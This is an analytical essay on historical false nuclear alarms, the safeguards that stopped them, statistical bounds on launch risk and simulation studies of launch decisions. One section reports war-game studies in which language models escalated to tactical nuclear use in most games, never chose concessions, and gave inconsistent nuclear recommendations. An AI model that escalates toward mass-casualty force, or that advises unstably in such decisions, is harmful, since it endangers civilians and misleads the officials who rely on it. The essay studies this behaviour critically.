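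Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. The United States and Russia have dedicated centres for exchanging notices of missile launches, but according to Chatham House, Norway and Russia still have no such arrangement.

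## What stopped people from acting on false warnings

Writers on these alarms have offered at least nine reasons why none of them led to a launch. Some concern how people recognised an alarm as false, and others what would have limited the damage if they had not. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each reason applied to the four best-known alarms, and when it would fail. "Unrecorded" means the available accounts do not mention the reason.

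| Explanation | Nov 1979 | June 1980 | Sept 1983 | Jan 1995 | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second source disagreed | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Weakly | One fault or event misleads both sources |
| The attack made no sense | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | A realistic mass attack |
| People expected a crisis before a war | Unrecorded | Unrecorded | Yes | Unrecorded | During a crisis |
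| Operators knew the system made mistakes | Unrecorded | By 6 June | Yes | Unrecorded | A system with a good reputation |
| Reversible steps came first | Yes | Yes | Available | Available | Silo missiles, which have no halfway step |
| Warning was separate from response | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Forces that react before anyone assesses the warning |
| Forces could survive a delay | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | An attack on the command system |
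| Individual judgment | Minor | Minor | Yes | Unclear | Someone else on duty |
| Luck | No US-Soviet crisis | Random numbers | Few missiles | Good relations | Any time |

### How people knew

The evidence is strongest for the second source. Records from November 1979 and June 1980 show officers comparing a screen full of missiles with sensors that had detected none. They could do this because the faults were in the computers that handled the sensor data. In 1983 the fault was in the satellite system, which also produced the picture Petrov's operators were watching. The radars could not have helped him in the two minutes he took.

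NORAD's rule for comparing sources would have been easier to satisfy in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, the general assessment of how likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. During a severe crisis the intelligence would already have been positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could have been enough.

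An attack is more likely during a crisis, so it is reasonable to take the crisis into account. But tension is not evidence that missiles are in the air, because it would be just as high if the alarm were false. If officers count tension as one of two sources, they seem to have an independent check but no longer do. Russian practice may have had a similar weakness. According to a Russian account that Barrett and colleagues cite, the warning system could send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, although the criteria for identifying targets might then be stricter.

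The implausibility of an apparent attack is a less dependable clue that a warning is false. It helped in June 1980, when the reported number of missiles kept changing, and in 1983, when Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. It didn't help in November 1979, because the test scenario had been written to look like a Soviet attack. If sunlight on high clouds caused the 1983 alarm, different clouds might have changed the number of missiles reported and made the attack more convincing. People can also invent a reason for an odd pattern. In 1995, one rocket seemed threatening because of the theory that a single warhead could be used to blind the radars.

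Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. Podvig, writing for Harvard's "Nuclear Crises Revisited" project, lists this kind of expectation among the three main factors that reduced the danger on the Soviet side. Soviet officers believed that a nuclear war would grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss a warning that came without either. Chatham House draws almost the opposite lesson from the same night, arguing that years of fear about an American first strike made the warning more credible. Both effects seem plausible. The expectation helps in calm periods, but anyone who held it during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 would have had a reason to believe an alarm.

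Petrov's low opinion of the equipment also helped. Twelve of the Oko satellites had already failed, according to Chatham House, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators generally regarded the warning system as unreliable and interpreted odd signals accordingly. Such distrust protects against false alarms only by making people doubt every alarm, including a real one, which Harold Brown worried about in 1980. As engineers make warning systems more reliable, operators also have less reason to doubt the next false alarm.

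Knowing about a fault does not always change what people do. On 6 June 1980, everyone involved knew that the system could generate false missile warnings, but SAC still started its bombers' engines.

### What would have limited a mistake

Starting the bombers' engines was a useful step that SAC's duty officer could take in the first two minutes and the crews could easily undo. The Soviet preliminary command had a similar advantage, but a more limited one because it removed a physical barrier to launch. A silo missile has no such intermediate step between sitting in the silo and being launched.

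Reversible steps are also less useful once a crisis has begun, because commanders have already taken many of them by the time a warning arrives. In 1962 American forces were at one of two raised alert levels for 30 days, and Soviet forces were on alert for nearly as long. According to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), 59 of the 60 American-designed Thor missiles in Britain were ready to fire within fifteen minutes throughout the crisis. The other side can also see some of these steps, which worried Marshall Shulman after the November 1979 alarm.

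The officers who decided whether an attack was under way did not control the weapons, and Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep warning and response separate. Because four Air Force commands shared the warning equipment, they recommended putting its management under one commander, but they thought a different commander should be responsible for responding to an attack. Nobody they asked disagreed, though they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question and called their conclusion intuitive.

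The June 1980 false alarm partly supports their intuition, because NORAD could tell SAC that no sensor had detected a launch. In the November 1979 false alarm, SAC and the Pentagon noticed NORAD's mistake. In both cases, it helped that another group was looking at different data. But the separation did not stop SAC from sending its crews to their aircraft before NORAD had made an assessment, and it would not have helped if both commands had received the same wrong sensor data.

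Podvig considers the overall Soviet posture perhaps the most important safeguard. Soviet planners expected to retaliate with whatever weapons survived an attack, and the United States could retaliate from its submarines, so leaders in both countries could wait without losing the ability to respond. This is the main reason to think that a false alarm would not have started a war even if it had reached them.

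Having a survivable force does not explain much of what happened in these cases, however. Duty officers and commanders dismissed the American alarms before anyone asked the president to decide, and there is no good evidence that a Soviet leader faced the choice in 1983. Yeltsin is the only possible exception. We therefore have almost no experience of a leader with a convincing false warning and a few minutes to decide, which is when a survivable force is supposed to help most.

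The safeguard also depends on leaders expecting both the weapons and the command system to survive. Russian policy may also have changed. The 2020 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision added the massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that the doctrine does not explicitly require those weapons to be nuclear. He suspects that procedures have stayed much the same and that Moscow may have chosen the wording to keep an attacker guessing. But he has no doubt that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

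### The right person at the right time

Chatham House reports that Petrov was on duty on the night of the alarm only because he was covering for a sick colleague, and suggests that his engineering background made him more inclined than others to question the computer. Blair, who knew him slightly, thought nobody had trained him to tick boxes and accept the machine's assessment as final.

A less famous false warning came through a telephone code rather than from a machine. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn his handlers of an imminent Soviet attack by telephoning twice, one minute apart, and blowing three short breaths each time. The Soviet authorities arrested him in October 1962. In November, just after the Cuban missile crisis, Gervase Cowell, who ran British intelligence's Moscow station, received the calls. According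 to Chatham House, Cowell used his own judgment and did not pass the warning on.

Cowell was right, but his success is uncomfortable because the two sides had agreed on the signal for exactly this purpose. If it had been genuine, his silence would have deprived his government of a warning that it might never have received from anyone else. Other officials could reasonably have passed the message on and said they did not believe it, which is roughly what Petrov did with his.

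Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) gives individuals like these much of the credit and notes that they often ignored protocol. But we remember them because they turned out to be right. Individual judgment also caused some of the trouble. The Soviet radar commander used his own judgment when he ran a training attack for a visitor in 1978, as did the Pentagon duty officer who called a higher-level conference on 3 June 1980 after NORAD had said the data were false.

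More people can make such mistakes in a crisis. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, argues that organisational malfunction could have caused an inadvertent war that year, because people across many layers of both militaries could affect the outcome. If 1,000 people each have a 99.9% chance of acting sensibly, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them will is about 37%. Most individual mistakes would do no harm, but good judgment by leaders is not enough if someone lower down can start something that is hard to stop.

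### What a crisis does to the list

A crisis can weaken several of these safeguards at once, like a common-cause failure affecting both procedures and people. People have more reason to expect war, NORAD's rule on sources may be easier to satisfy, and commanders have already taken many of the reversible steps. Officers may also interpret a failed sensor as sabotage, whereas in peacetime they would call a technician.

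If NORAD's test data had reached the live screens during a confrontation as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, the attack would still have looked realistic, and officers would have been expecting one. Most of their protection would have come from the satellites and radars, which were working and showed no missiles. That would probably have been enough if the officers trusted the sensors over the screens. A false satellite report during the same crisis would have been much worse, because the sensor itself would have been wrong and the political situation would have seemed to confirm the report.

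### Did the system work, or were people lucky?

American officials generally thought the system had worked. Odom prepared a cover note on the November 1979 alarm for Brzezinski to send Carter, which summarised Brown as concluding that the system "has been vindicated". Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents over a much longer period. He found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and he judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of what he calls nuclear alarmism and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

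Weiner (2023) objects to the way such accounts treat each incident as an exception. They assume that deterrence tends to fail safe because calm people and technical safeguards prevent the worst, which makes the remaining problems seem tolerable. She points out that the record would look much the same if the good outcomes had been coincidences. She takes the argument about luck from Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) criticizes scholars for failing to account for luck, which military and political leaders have long acknowledged. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), warns that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

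Part of this disagreement is about what "close" means. After the false attack appeared in November 1979, a wrongful launch still required the Threat Assessment Conference to accept the warning, someone to convene a Missile Attack Conference, and Carter to order a launch. Tertrais seems right that the world was some distance from war if we count the steps that remained. But those steps are reassuring only if each was likely to stop the process, and nobody had ever tested the last two with a convincing false alarm.

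Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives the most developed version of the pessimistic case. Sagan compared two theories of dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation with enough backups and training can operate such technology safely for a long time. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little time to intervene. Sagan thought the near misses he found in the archives counted against high reliability theory. He gave more credit to individual common sense, restraint by people outside the organisation, and luck.

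*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, applies the same theory to nuclear alert and launch systems. The events of June 1980 fit the theory well. The false missile reports came from a routine check meant to make communications more reliable, and a conference apparently called to end the alert led to an aircraft taking off.

Still, the theory explains the smaller accidents better than it explains the absence of a nuclear war. A supporter can always attribute that absence to luck, which makes the theory hard to refute. The American system in 1980 was also more loosely coupled at the end than at the beginning. A warning could start engines almost automatically, but no missile could be launched until the president gave an order. Launching on warning tightens the coupling at the end because it leaves the president so little time.

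Many people credit a mixture of factors. Nunn and Moniz, a former senator and a former energy secretary who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cite prudent leadership, military professionalism, good luck and divine providence. In *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, Knopf (2024) looks beyond false alarms to explain why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. He thinks deterrence, the weapons' lack of battlefield uses, a moral taboo and luck each account for part of it.

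Luck is most useful as an explanation when we can name the lucky circumstance. In June 1980 the chip happened to send different numbers to different command posts, which made the error easier to spot. Petrov was also on duty by luck, but the command posts above him that could have caught the error were there by design. The evidence on the individual alarms mostly favours the sceptics, because other people or other sensors would probably have exposed each mistake. We can learn much less from it about a convincing alarm in a crisis, because we don't know much about any such case.

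### What a clean record proves

Hart and Goldwater's figures show how little one can infer from the absence of a wrongful launch. Suppose that every conference had the same probability p of ending in one, and that the outcome of each was independent of the others. The probability of getting through n conferences without a wrongful launch is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

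p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If p were any higher, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

| Record without a wrongful launch | Number of events | 95% upper bound per event |
|---|---|---|
| Possible-threat conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2.0% |
| Threat Assessment Conferences, same period | 4 | 53% |
| Missile Attack Conferences | 0 | No limit |

The 53% means only that four successes are too few to rule out a system that fails half the time. It does not mean that the system would probably have failed, and the true figure could be close to zero. The bound falls to 45% with the extra conference on GAO's list and to 35% with the seven that Odom's memos imply, so the dispute over the count doesn't make much difference.

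There were about 98 possible-threat conferences a year, so even a 2% failure rate would produce about two wrongful launches a year. Barrett and colleagues use annual counts for 1977 to 1983 that add up to 999 conferences. They appear to be counting the same kind, since one of their figures is the 78 that the senators gave for 1979. With no wrongful launch in 999 conferences, the upper bound falls to 0.3% per conference, but at the average number of conferences per year in that period, this still allows a wrongful launch roughly every two years and four months.

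A system that generates more trivial alarms will quickly build up a long record of successes without being any safer. Estimates of the annual risk depend instead on the number of years without a wrongful launch. If there has been no wrongful American launch in the 47 years since 1979, the upper bound on the annual risk is about 6%. At that rate, the chance of a wrongful launch within a decade would be nearly 50%.

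### Why the conferences were not alike

The calculation assumes that each of the 147 conferences was equally likely to go wrong. Most of them probably involved a single odd signal that any trained officer would have dismissed, but in November 1979 officers saw what looked like a mass attack. Their success with easy cases is weak evidence of how they would handle hard ones.

For example, suppose that one possible-threat conference in 100 presents convincing evidence of an attack, and that officers and leaders would wrongly launch in half of those cases but never in the others. The failure rate is then 0.5% per conference, and the chance of getting through 147 conferences without a launch is 48%. A system that failed in half of the cases with convincing evidence would therefore have about an even chance of producing the record that Hart and Goldwater found.

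None of the 147 conferences took place during a nuclear crisis like the one in 1962. If failure is much more likely in a crisis, the bound applies only to calmer periods.

The conferences were not independent either. The same chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June, and people handled the second faster because they remembered the first. Such learning makes later failures less likely, as do repairs. But the same command posts used the same procedures throughout, so all 147 conferences could have shared a procedural flaw that only a convincing alarm would expose. In that case, the later successes provide very little evidence beyond what the first few provided.

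The surviving records also come disproportionately from periods that ended well, because a false alarm that caused a full-scale war might leave nobody to report it. Pelopidas calls this a survivability bias in the scholarship. Secrecy adds another bias, since it could hide both serious incidents and routine successes. Podvig says that there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet accidents, and that without a systematic account it is impossible to tell whether the institutions learned from them. Sagan suspected that he had found only a small part of the American cases.

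### Getting more out of the near misses

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, thinks we can learn more by looking at how each success came about. He compares each year without a nuclear war to a coin toss that lands on tails. If the coin falls flat every time, it is probably heavily weighted towards tails, but if it sometimes balances on its edge before falling, heads is more likely than we would estimate from the number of tails alone. He counts 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, as a toss that balanced on its edge, and cites Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of war had been between one in three and even.

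This is a sensible way to use the evidence, but it requires someone to judge how close each incident came to war, and Tertrais and Chatham House disagree about that. An analyst who believes that Petrov prevented a war will count the 1983 alarm as a very near miss, while one who believes that his superiors would have dismissed it anyway will count it as a minor incident.

Hellman (2020) estimates the annual risk of a full-scale nuclear war only to within a factor of about ten. He considers 10% a year almost certainly too high. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2020 without such a war would have been about one in 2,700, compared with 47% at 1% a year and 93% at 0.1%. The absence of such a war is therefore strong evidence against 10%, but it hardly distinguishes between 1% and 0.1%. Scouras, an analyst at Johns Hopkins, concludes that case studies, expert judgment, probability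 models and the theory of complex systems can't individually settle how large the risk is, and that analysts have to combine them.

Barrett and colleagues did combine some of them, for the narrower case of an American or Russian launch on a false alarm. Their average estimate was about 2% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to about 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. So about half the risk in their main estimate came from crises, even though their assumptions imply the two countries would be in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time.

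For the last decision, the model uses the probability that a leader would launch after a false alarm had reached the top. They started by treating every probability from zero to one as equally plausible, which gives an average of one in two. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which they took Yeltsin to have considered the warning and decided against launching. That case lowers the average probability of launch to one in three. They had no cases from crises, so the average there stays at one in two.

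If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin, that success no longer counts, and the figure for calm periods also rises to one in two. Evidence that a famous close call was not very close would therefore raise this part of the estimate. The increase would not show that leaders are more likely to launch, because with one case or none, the starting assumptions determine most of the answer. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this sort probably make some of their probabilities too high.

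## Experiments on launch decisions and machine advice

Because real cases are scarce, researchers also use simulations. In some, students or policy professionals play the president, and in a growing number, language models do. Separate studies test whether people accept a machine's identification of a threat.

### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, the political scientist who objects to treating each near miss as an exception, built a virtual-reality simulation with Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says the pair recruited Princeton students and Washington policy professionals and collected data from September to December 2021.

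Borger (2021) described his own turn in the simulation in a Guardian article, *'15 minutes to save the world'*. A siren went off in the Oval Office, and a military officer led him to an underground room. A voice reported that Russia had launched 299 missiles and that there was high confidence they were heading for the United States. The voice said they were most likely aimed at the ICBM silos and would kill about 2 million Americans. The clock on the table showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. A general told him that the country would lose its entire ICBM force if he did not decide before the clock reached zero.

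An aide then laid out three options, all strikes on Russia. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million people, the next 10 to 25 million, and the largest 30 to 45 million.

Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning. His aides said nobody could know for sure, and his national security adviser recalled a recent briefing that the warning network had repelled such an attack. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike only after the first missiles had landed and the attack had been confirmed.

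Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants in the simulation so far had picked one of the three strikes. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds launched, even when the simulation warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The two descriptions don't quite match, perhaps because Kütt was speaking before the study had finished, or because a delayed strike like Borger's could be counted as launching or not launching. Neither gives the number of participants. Weiner said that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some may have picked an option just to make the experience stop.

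Parts of the setting are realistic. Blair reported that key advisers often missed real conference calls, and the general's manner resembles what he called jamming the president. The time limit was, if anything, generous, since a president who waited for radar would have about seven and a half minutes by the estimates used earlier. Students are a poor stand-in for a president, but perhaps a better one than they seem, because the researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill.

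The bigger problem is that participants knew they had put on a headset to experience a nuclear attack, while a real president would know, or should know, that every previous warning had been false. In addition, the project's main supporter was Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and Borger wrote that the exercise was meant to underline how impossible the choice is.

The designers deliberately left it unclear what happened after the decision, so nobody can say which participants were right. The two-thirds figure therefore measures willingness to launch on a convincing warning, not an error rate. Substituting it for the probabilities that Barrett and colleagues assumed for a leader's final decision raises their estimate of the annual risk of a mistaken launch from about 2% to a little over 3%. This is a small change given how wide their range was, and it would be unwise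 to rely on a simulation for more than that.

Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the gameplay and follow-up interviews for *Nuclear Biscuit*, with a release date of December 2025. The transcripts should eventually show how many people questioned the warning before choosing, which matters more for false alarms than the final tally of choices.

### Putting "don't launch" on the list

A president can always decline to launch, but the aide in the simulation did not offer that choice. Weiner suspected that this affected the result and tested the idea in a survey experiment. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025), more people chose not to launch when that option was explicitly listed, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties.

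Weiner concludes that these people wanted not to launch but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option they had not been offered. That is plausible, though people also take a printed option as a sign that someone in authority considers it respectable. Either way, whoever writes the list has considerable influence over the decision. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, 2026) still listed the study of these choice sets as a manuscript, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

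Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, found a related effect with a different scenario. Their respondents could end a war with Iran, and save American troops, by using a nuclear weapon first. Some people who refused to strike when they had only one strike to consider chose the smaller strike when they were offered two, one that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. The three options given to Borger could have worked the same way, and he described the one that killed at least five million people as the most moderate.

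The scenario in Slovic, Peterson and colleagues' *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) otherwise differs from a missile warning. It involves no incoming missiles, no doubtful sensor and no risk of losing the silos, so it is evidence of how people compare strikes rather than how they respond to a warning. In a lecture reported by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner concluded more broadly that emotion and intuition dominate these decisions and that people may form their preferences on the spot. If so, a leader's calm statements in advance about riding out an attack are weak evidence of what he or she would do.

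### Accepting the machine's answer

Unlike the officers of 1979 and 1980, participants in the Nuclear Biscuit could not examine the sensor data. For people who can, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test in a military setting, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with a decision aid. The experiment varied whether the advice came from a human or an AI system, how much confidence the aid deserved, and whether the advice was right. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and a better description of the aid's competence also affected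 the answers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a follow-up that compares participants from the US Military Academy with the general public, uses a design that helps separate bias from ordinary agreement. Each participant classified ten aircraft, five fairly easy and five harder, and gave a first answer before seeing any advice. Participants then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. If someone switches from a right answer to the machine's wrong one, the advice has clearly done harm.

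However, changing an answer is often sensible. Someone who is right 70% of the time should usually defer to an aid that is right 90% of the time. Missile warning is a special case because almost every severe alarm is false, so deference that would do little harm in an aircraft test could be very harmful. A reviewer who catches 95% of false alarms would do excellently in most experiments, but with two severe false alarms a year, that reviewer would miss one about every ten years.

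It is unclear how far such findings apply to trained crews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts working in their own field did detect the bias, but found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge things they knew and cared little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and a hurried worker has little reason to question a machine's advice on such tasks.

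In 2003, however, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War. According to US Army findings recounted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the operators had the final decision to fire in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question". The operators were trained people doing their own job, and they had a strong reason to get it right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses air defence as one of three case studies, alongside Tesla's driver assistance and airliners, and warns that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

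Expertise probably helps most when the expert can check a warning against other evidence. SAC's duty officer could telephone NORAD and learn that no sensor had detected a launch. A Patriot crew with seconds to act on one radar's identification had much less evidence to check it against.

Research on automation in nuclear settings has mostly addressed other questions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that in nuclear coercion, automating a threat may make it more credible because humans have less room to back down. This gives governments a reason to want less human control, but it doesn't show whether a person would spot a false alarm.

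### Language models in nuclear crises

Work with language models has moved faster than work with human players because models cost less and can play without breaks. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

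Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 14 appearances. The table shows the share of appearances in which a model reached each level. Tactical use means limited nuclear strikes, and strategic war means a full exchange.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
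| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The study became famous for a claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats. In Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, which do not involve using weapons. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of their 42 appearances, or about 76%, which is still very high. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

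GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in the twelve games that had a deadline. It used tactical weapons in all of its deadline games but in only 17% of its open-ended appearances, apparently one of six. It also won 75% of its deadline games but lost all the open-ended ones against its rivals. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

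These deadlines also differ from a president's. They were counted in turns, and a model went through the same stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. As the deadline approached, the model was running out of chances to avoid defeat. This resembles the general's warning that the ICBM force is about to be lost, so the result may help us understand the pull of "use it or lose it", but we can learn little from it about having too few minutes to check the evidence.

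Models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often in a larger study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model, but chose actual use less than 2% of the time.

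GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models cannot fully explain the gap between their results. Part of the gap comes from length. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game. The rest of the gap, from 28% to 64%, presumably comes from having an opponent who escalates, a position that can be lost, and many more kinds of nuclear action available.

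The benchmark's results on consistency are more relevant to anyone considering a model as an adviser. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. An official who asked once could not tell whether the answer was stable. Asking five times would help expose an unstable answer, but matching answers from one model are not independent checks, just as repeated readings from one faulty radar are not. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

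The rate of nuclear options also depended on the country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

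Studies from 2024 had already found models escalating in war games. In Rivera and colleagues' games between invented countries, most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Neither of the 2026 studies shows how human players would have done in the same games, and developers have since replaced many of the models.

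### Why an escalation game does not test a false alarm

A player in Payne's game could be sure that an attack had happened, even if it did not know why. In a false alarm, the people deciding how to respond cannot be sure that there has been an attack.

The game's closest equivalent to a false alarm is its accident rule. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model knew that it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars began this way, while Gemini chose its one strategic war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a sardonic forum post, takes its headline from those three cases, but the ratio mostly reflects how often the designer caused accidents. These accidents are also closer to the misread Norwegian rocket than to the alarms caused by sunlight on clouds or a faulty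 chip, because the opponent saw a real escalation and had to guess the intention behind it.

The benchmark is also limited because its answer list has no option to ask for more information, as officers did in almost every alarm that ended well.

Measuring skill at recognising false alarms also requires cases where the experimenter knows whether the warning is real. Suppose two advisers each receive 50 real warnings and 50 false ones. The first confirms 10 of each, and the second confirms 45 real ones and 5 false ones. An escalation game would rank the first as safer because it confirms only 20 warnings, against 50 for the second. It might be, but it does no better than chance at telling real warnings from false ones. It also confirms twice as many false alarms as the second and misses 40 real attacks.

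### Would the person in the loop hold back?

Most participants in The Nuclear Biscuit launched, although they needed nobody's permission and could have refused without penalty. This is evidence against relying on human hesitation for the final decision, though people who are reassured by having a human in the loop often assume that a human will hesitate where a machine would not. The usual counterexample is Petrov, who doubted his computer partly because five missiles made no sense as an attack. But his job was to judge the warning, and he was not given a list of strikes to choose from.

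This difference in roles may explain much of the contrast between the historical record and the simulation. The officers who dismissed the American alarms had sensor data to compare with the screen, and a finding of "no attack" was a normal way to finish their work. The simulated president had a summary, limited time and three options for retaliating. Putting the same people in both roles would help test this explanation, because we can't yet rule out that warning officers are simply more sceptical than students and policy professionals.

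The model studies do not show whether people or models are the safer choice. They tested models acting alone, but the more likely arrangement is a model that summarises the evidence for an official, who then decides. The official might discount an aggressive recommendation, or might accept it as the Patriot crews accepted their radar. Jensen and colleagues say this combination still needs study.

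A good experiment on this would be hard to design. Under the earlier peacetime assumptions, there are about 2,000 severe false alarms for every real attack, so a participant who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The experimenter would have to make real attacks much more common to test whether participants could recognise one, and participants who knew this would have good reason to believe the next alarm.

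## Reducing the need for a fast decision

Most people who played the president in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation chose to launch. Real leaders might do the same, so it would help if they lost little by waiting. Some measures give leaders more minutes to decide, and others ensure that the country could still retaliate after that time ran out.

Most of these measures involve a trade-off. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) distinguishes the danger that a leader might start a nuclear war deliberately, for fear of being struck first, from the danger that a leader might start one by mistake. The ability to launch quickly makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, thinks the debate has stalled because each side worries mainly about one of these dangers.

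### Seven more minutes

On the time budget used earlier, a president facing an ICBM attack has to decide by about minute 23 of 30. A president who let that deadline pass would have to wait about seven minutes to find out whether the attack was real. The wait is the same for a submarine missile with a fifteen-minute flight, where the deadline is minute 8. In practice the wait would be somewhat longer, since warheads might arrive over a period and reports of explosions would have to get through.

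The first seven minutes or so of extra delay therefore help far more against a false alarm than any delay after that. The table shows the approximate benefits and drawbacks of each measure.

| Measure | Time gained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and command posts that survive an attack | Hours or days | Heavy spending, with no guarantee that it works |
| Riding out | Seven minutes to learn the truth, then hours | Most of the silo missiles, and perhaps the leaders |
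| Delayed launch order | At least the same seven minutes | Someone else has to make the final check |
| Safety switch in each silo | A few minutes | Easy to reverse and hard for others to verify |
| Warheads stored away from missiles | Hours to months | Vulnerable depots, and a possible race to rearm |
| Retiring silo missiles | As for riding out, but permanent | Fewer targets for an attacker to worry about |
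| Notice of launches | None once an alarm starts, but it may prevent one | Very little |
| Direct line between capitals | None, and a call uses up part of the window | Very little |

### Riding out, and who would be left to give the order

A president could immediately adopt a policy of riding out an attack before retaliating, without buying anything. The United States would probably lose most of its roughly 400 silo missiles in a real attack, but the Congressional Research Service notes that even during the Cold War a president could have delayed the response, because bombers could leave their bases early and the submarine missiles might survive.

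But the policy is just as easy to drop, even in the middle of an alarm. Blair thought leaders would have a strong reason to drop it. In his account, which Ford summarises, the weak point was the command system. By the early 1970s the United States had at least twice as many weapons that could survive a Soviet attack as it could have controlled afterwards. A president who expects to lose the ability to give orders has a reason to order a launch early, whatever the official policy is.

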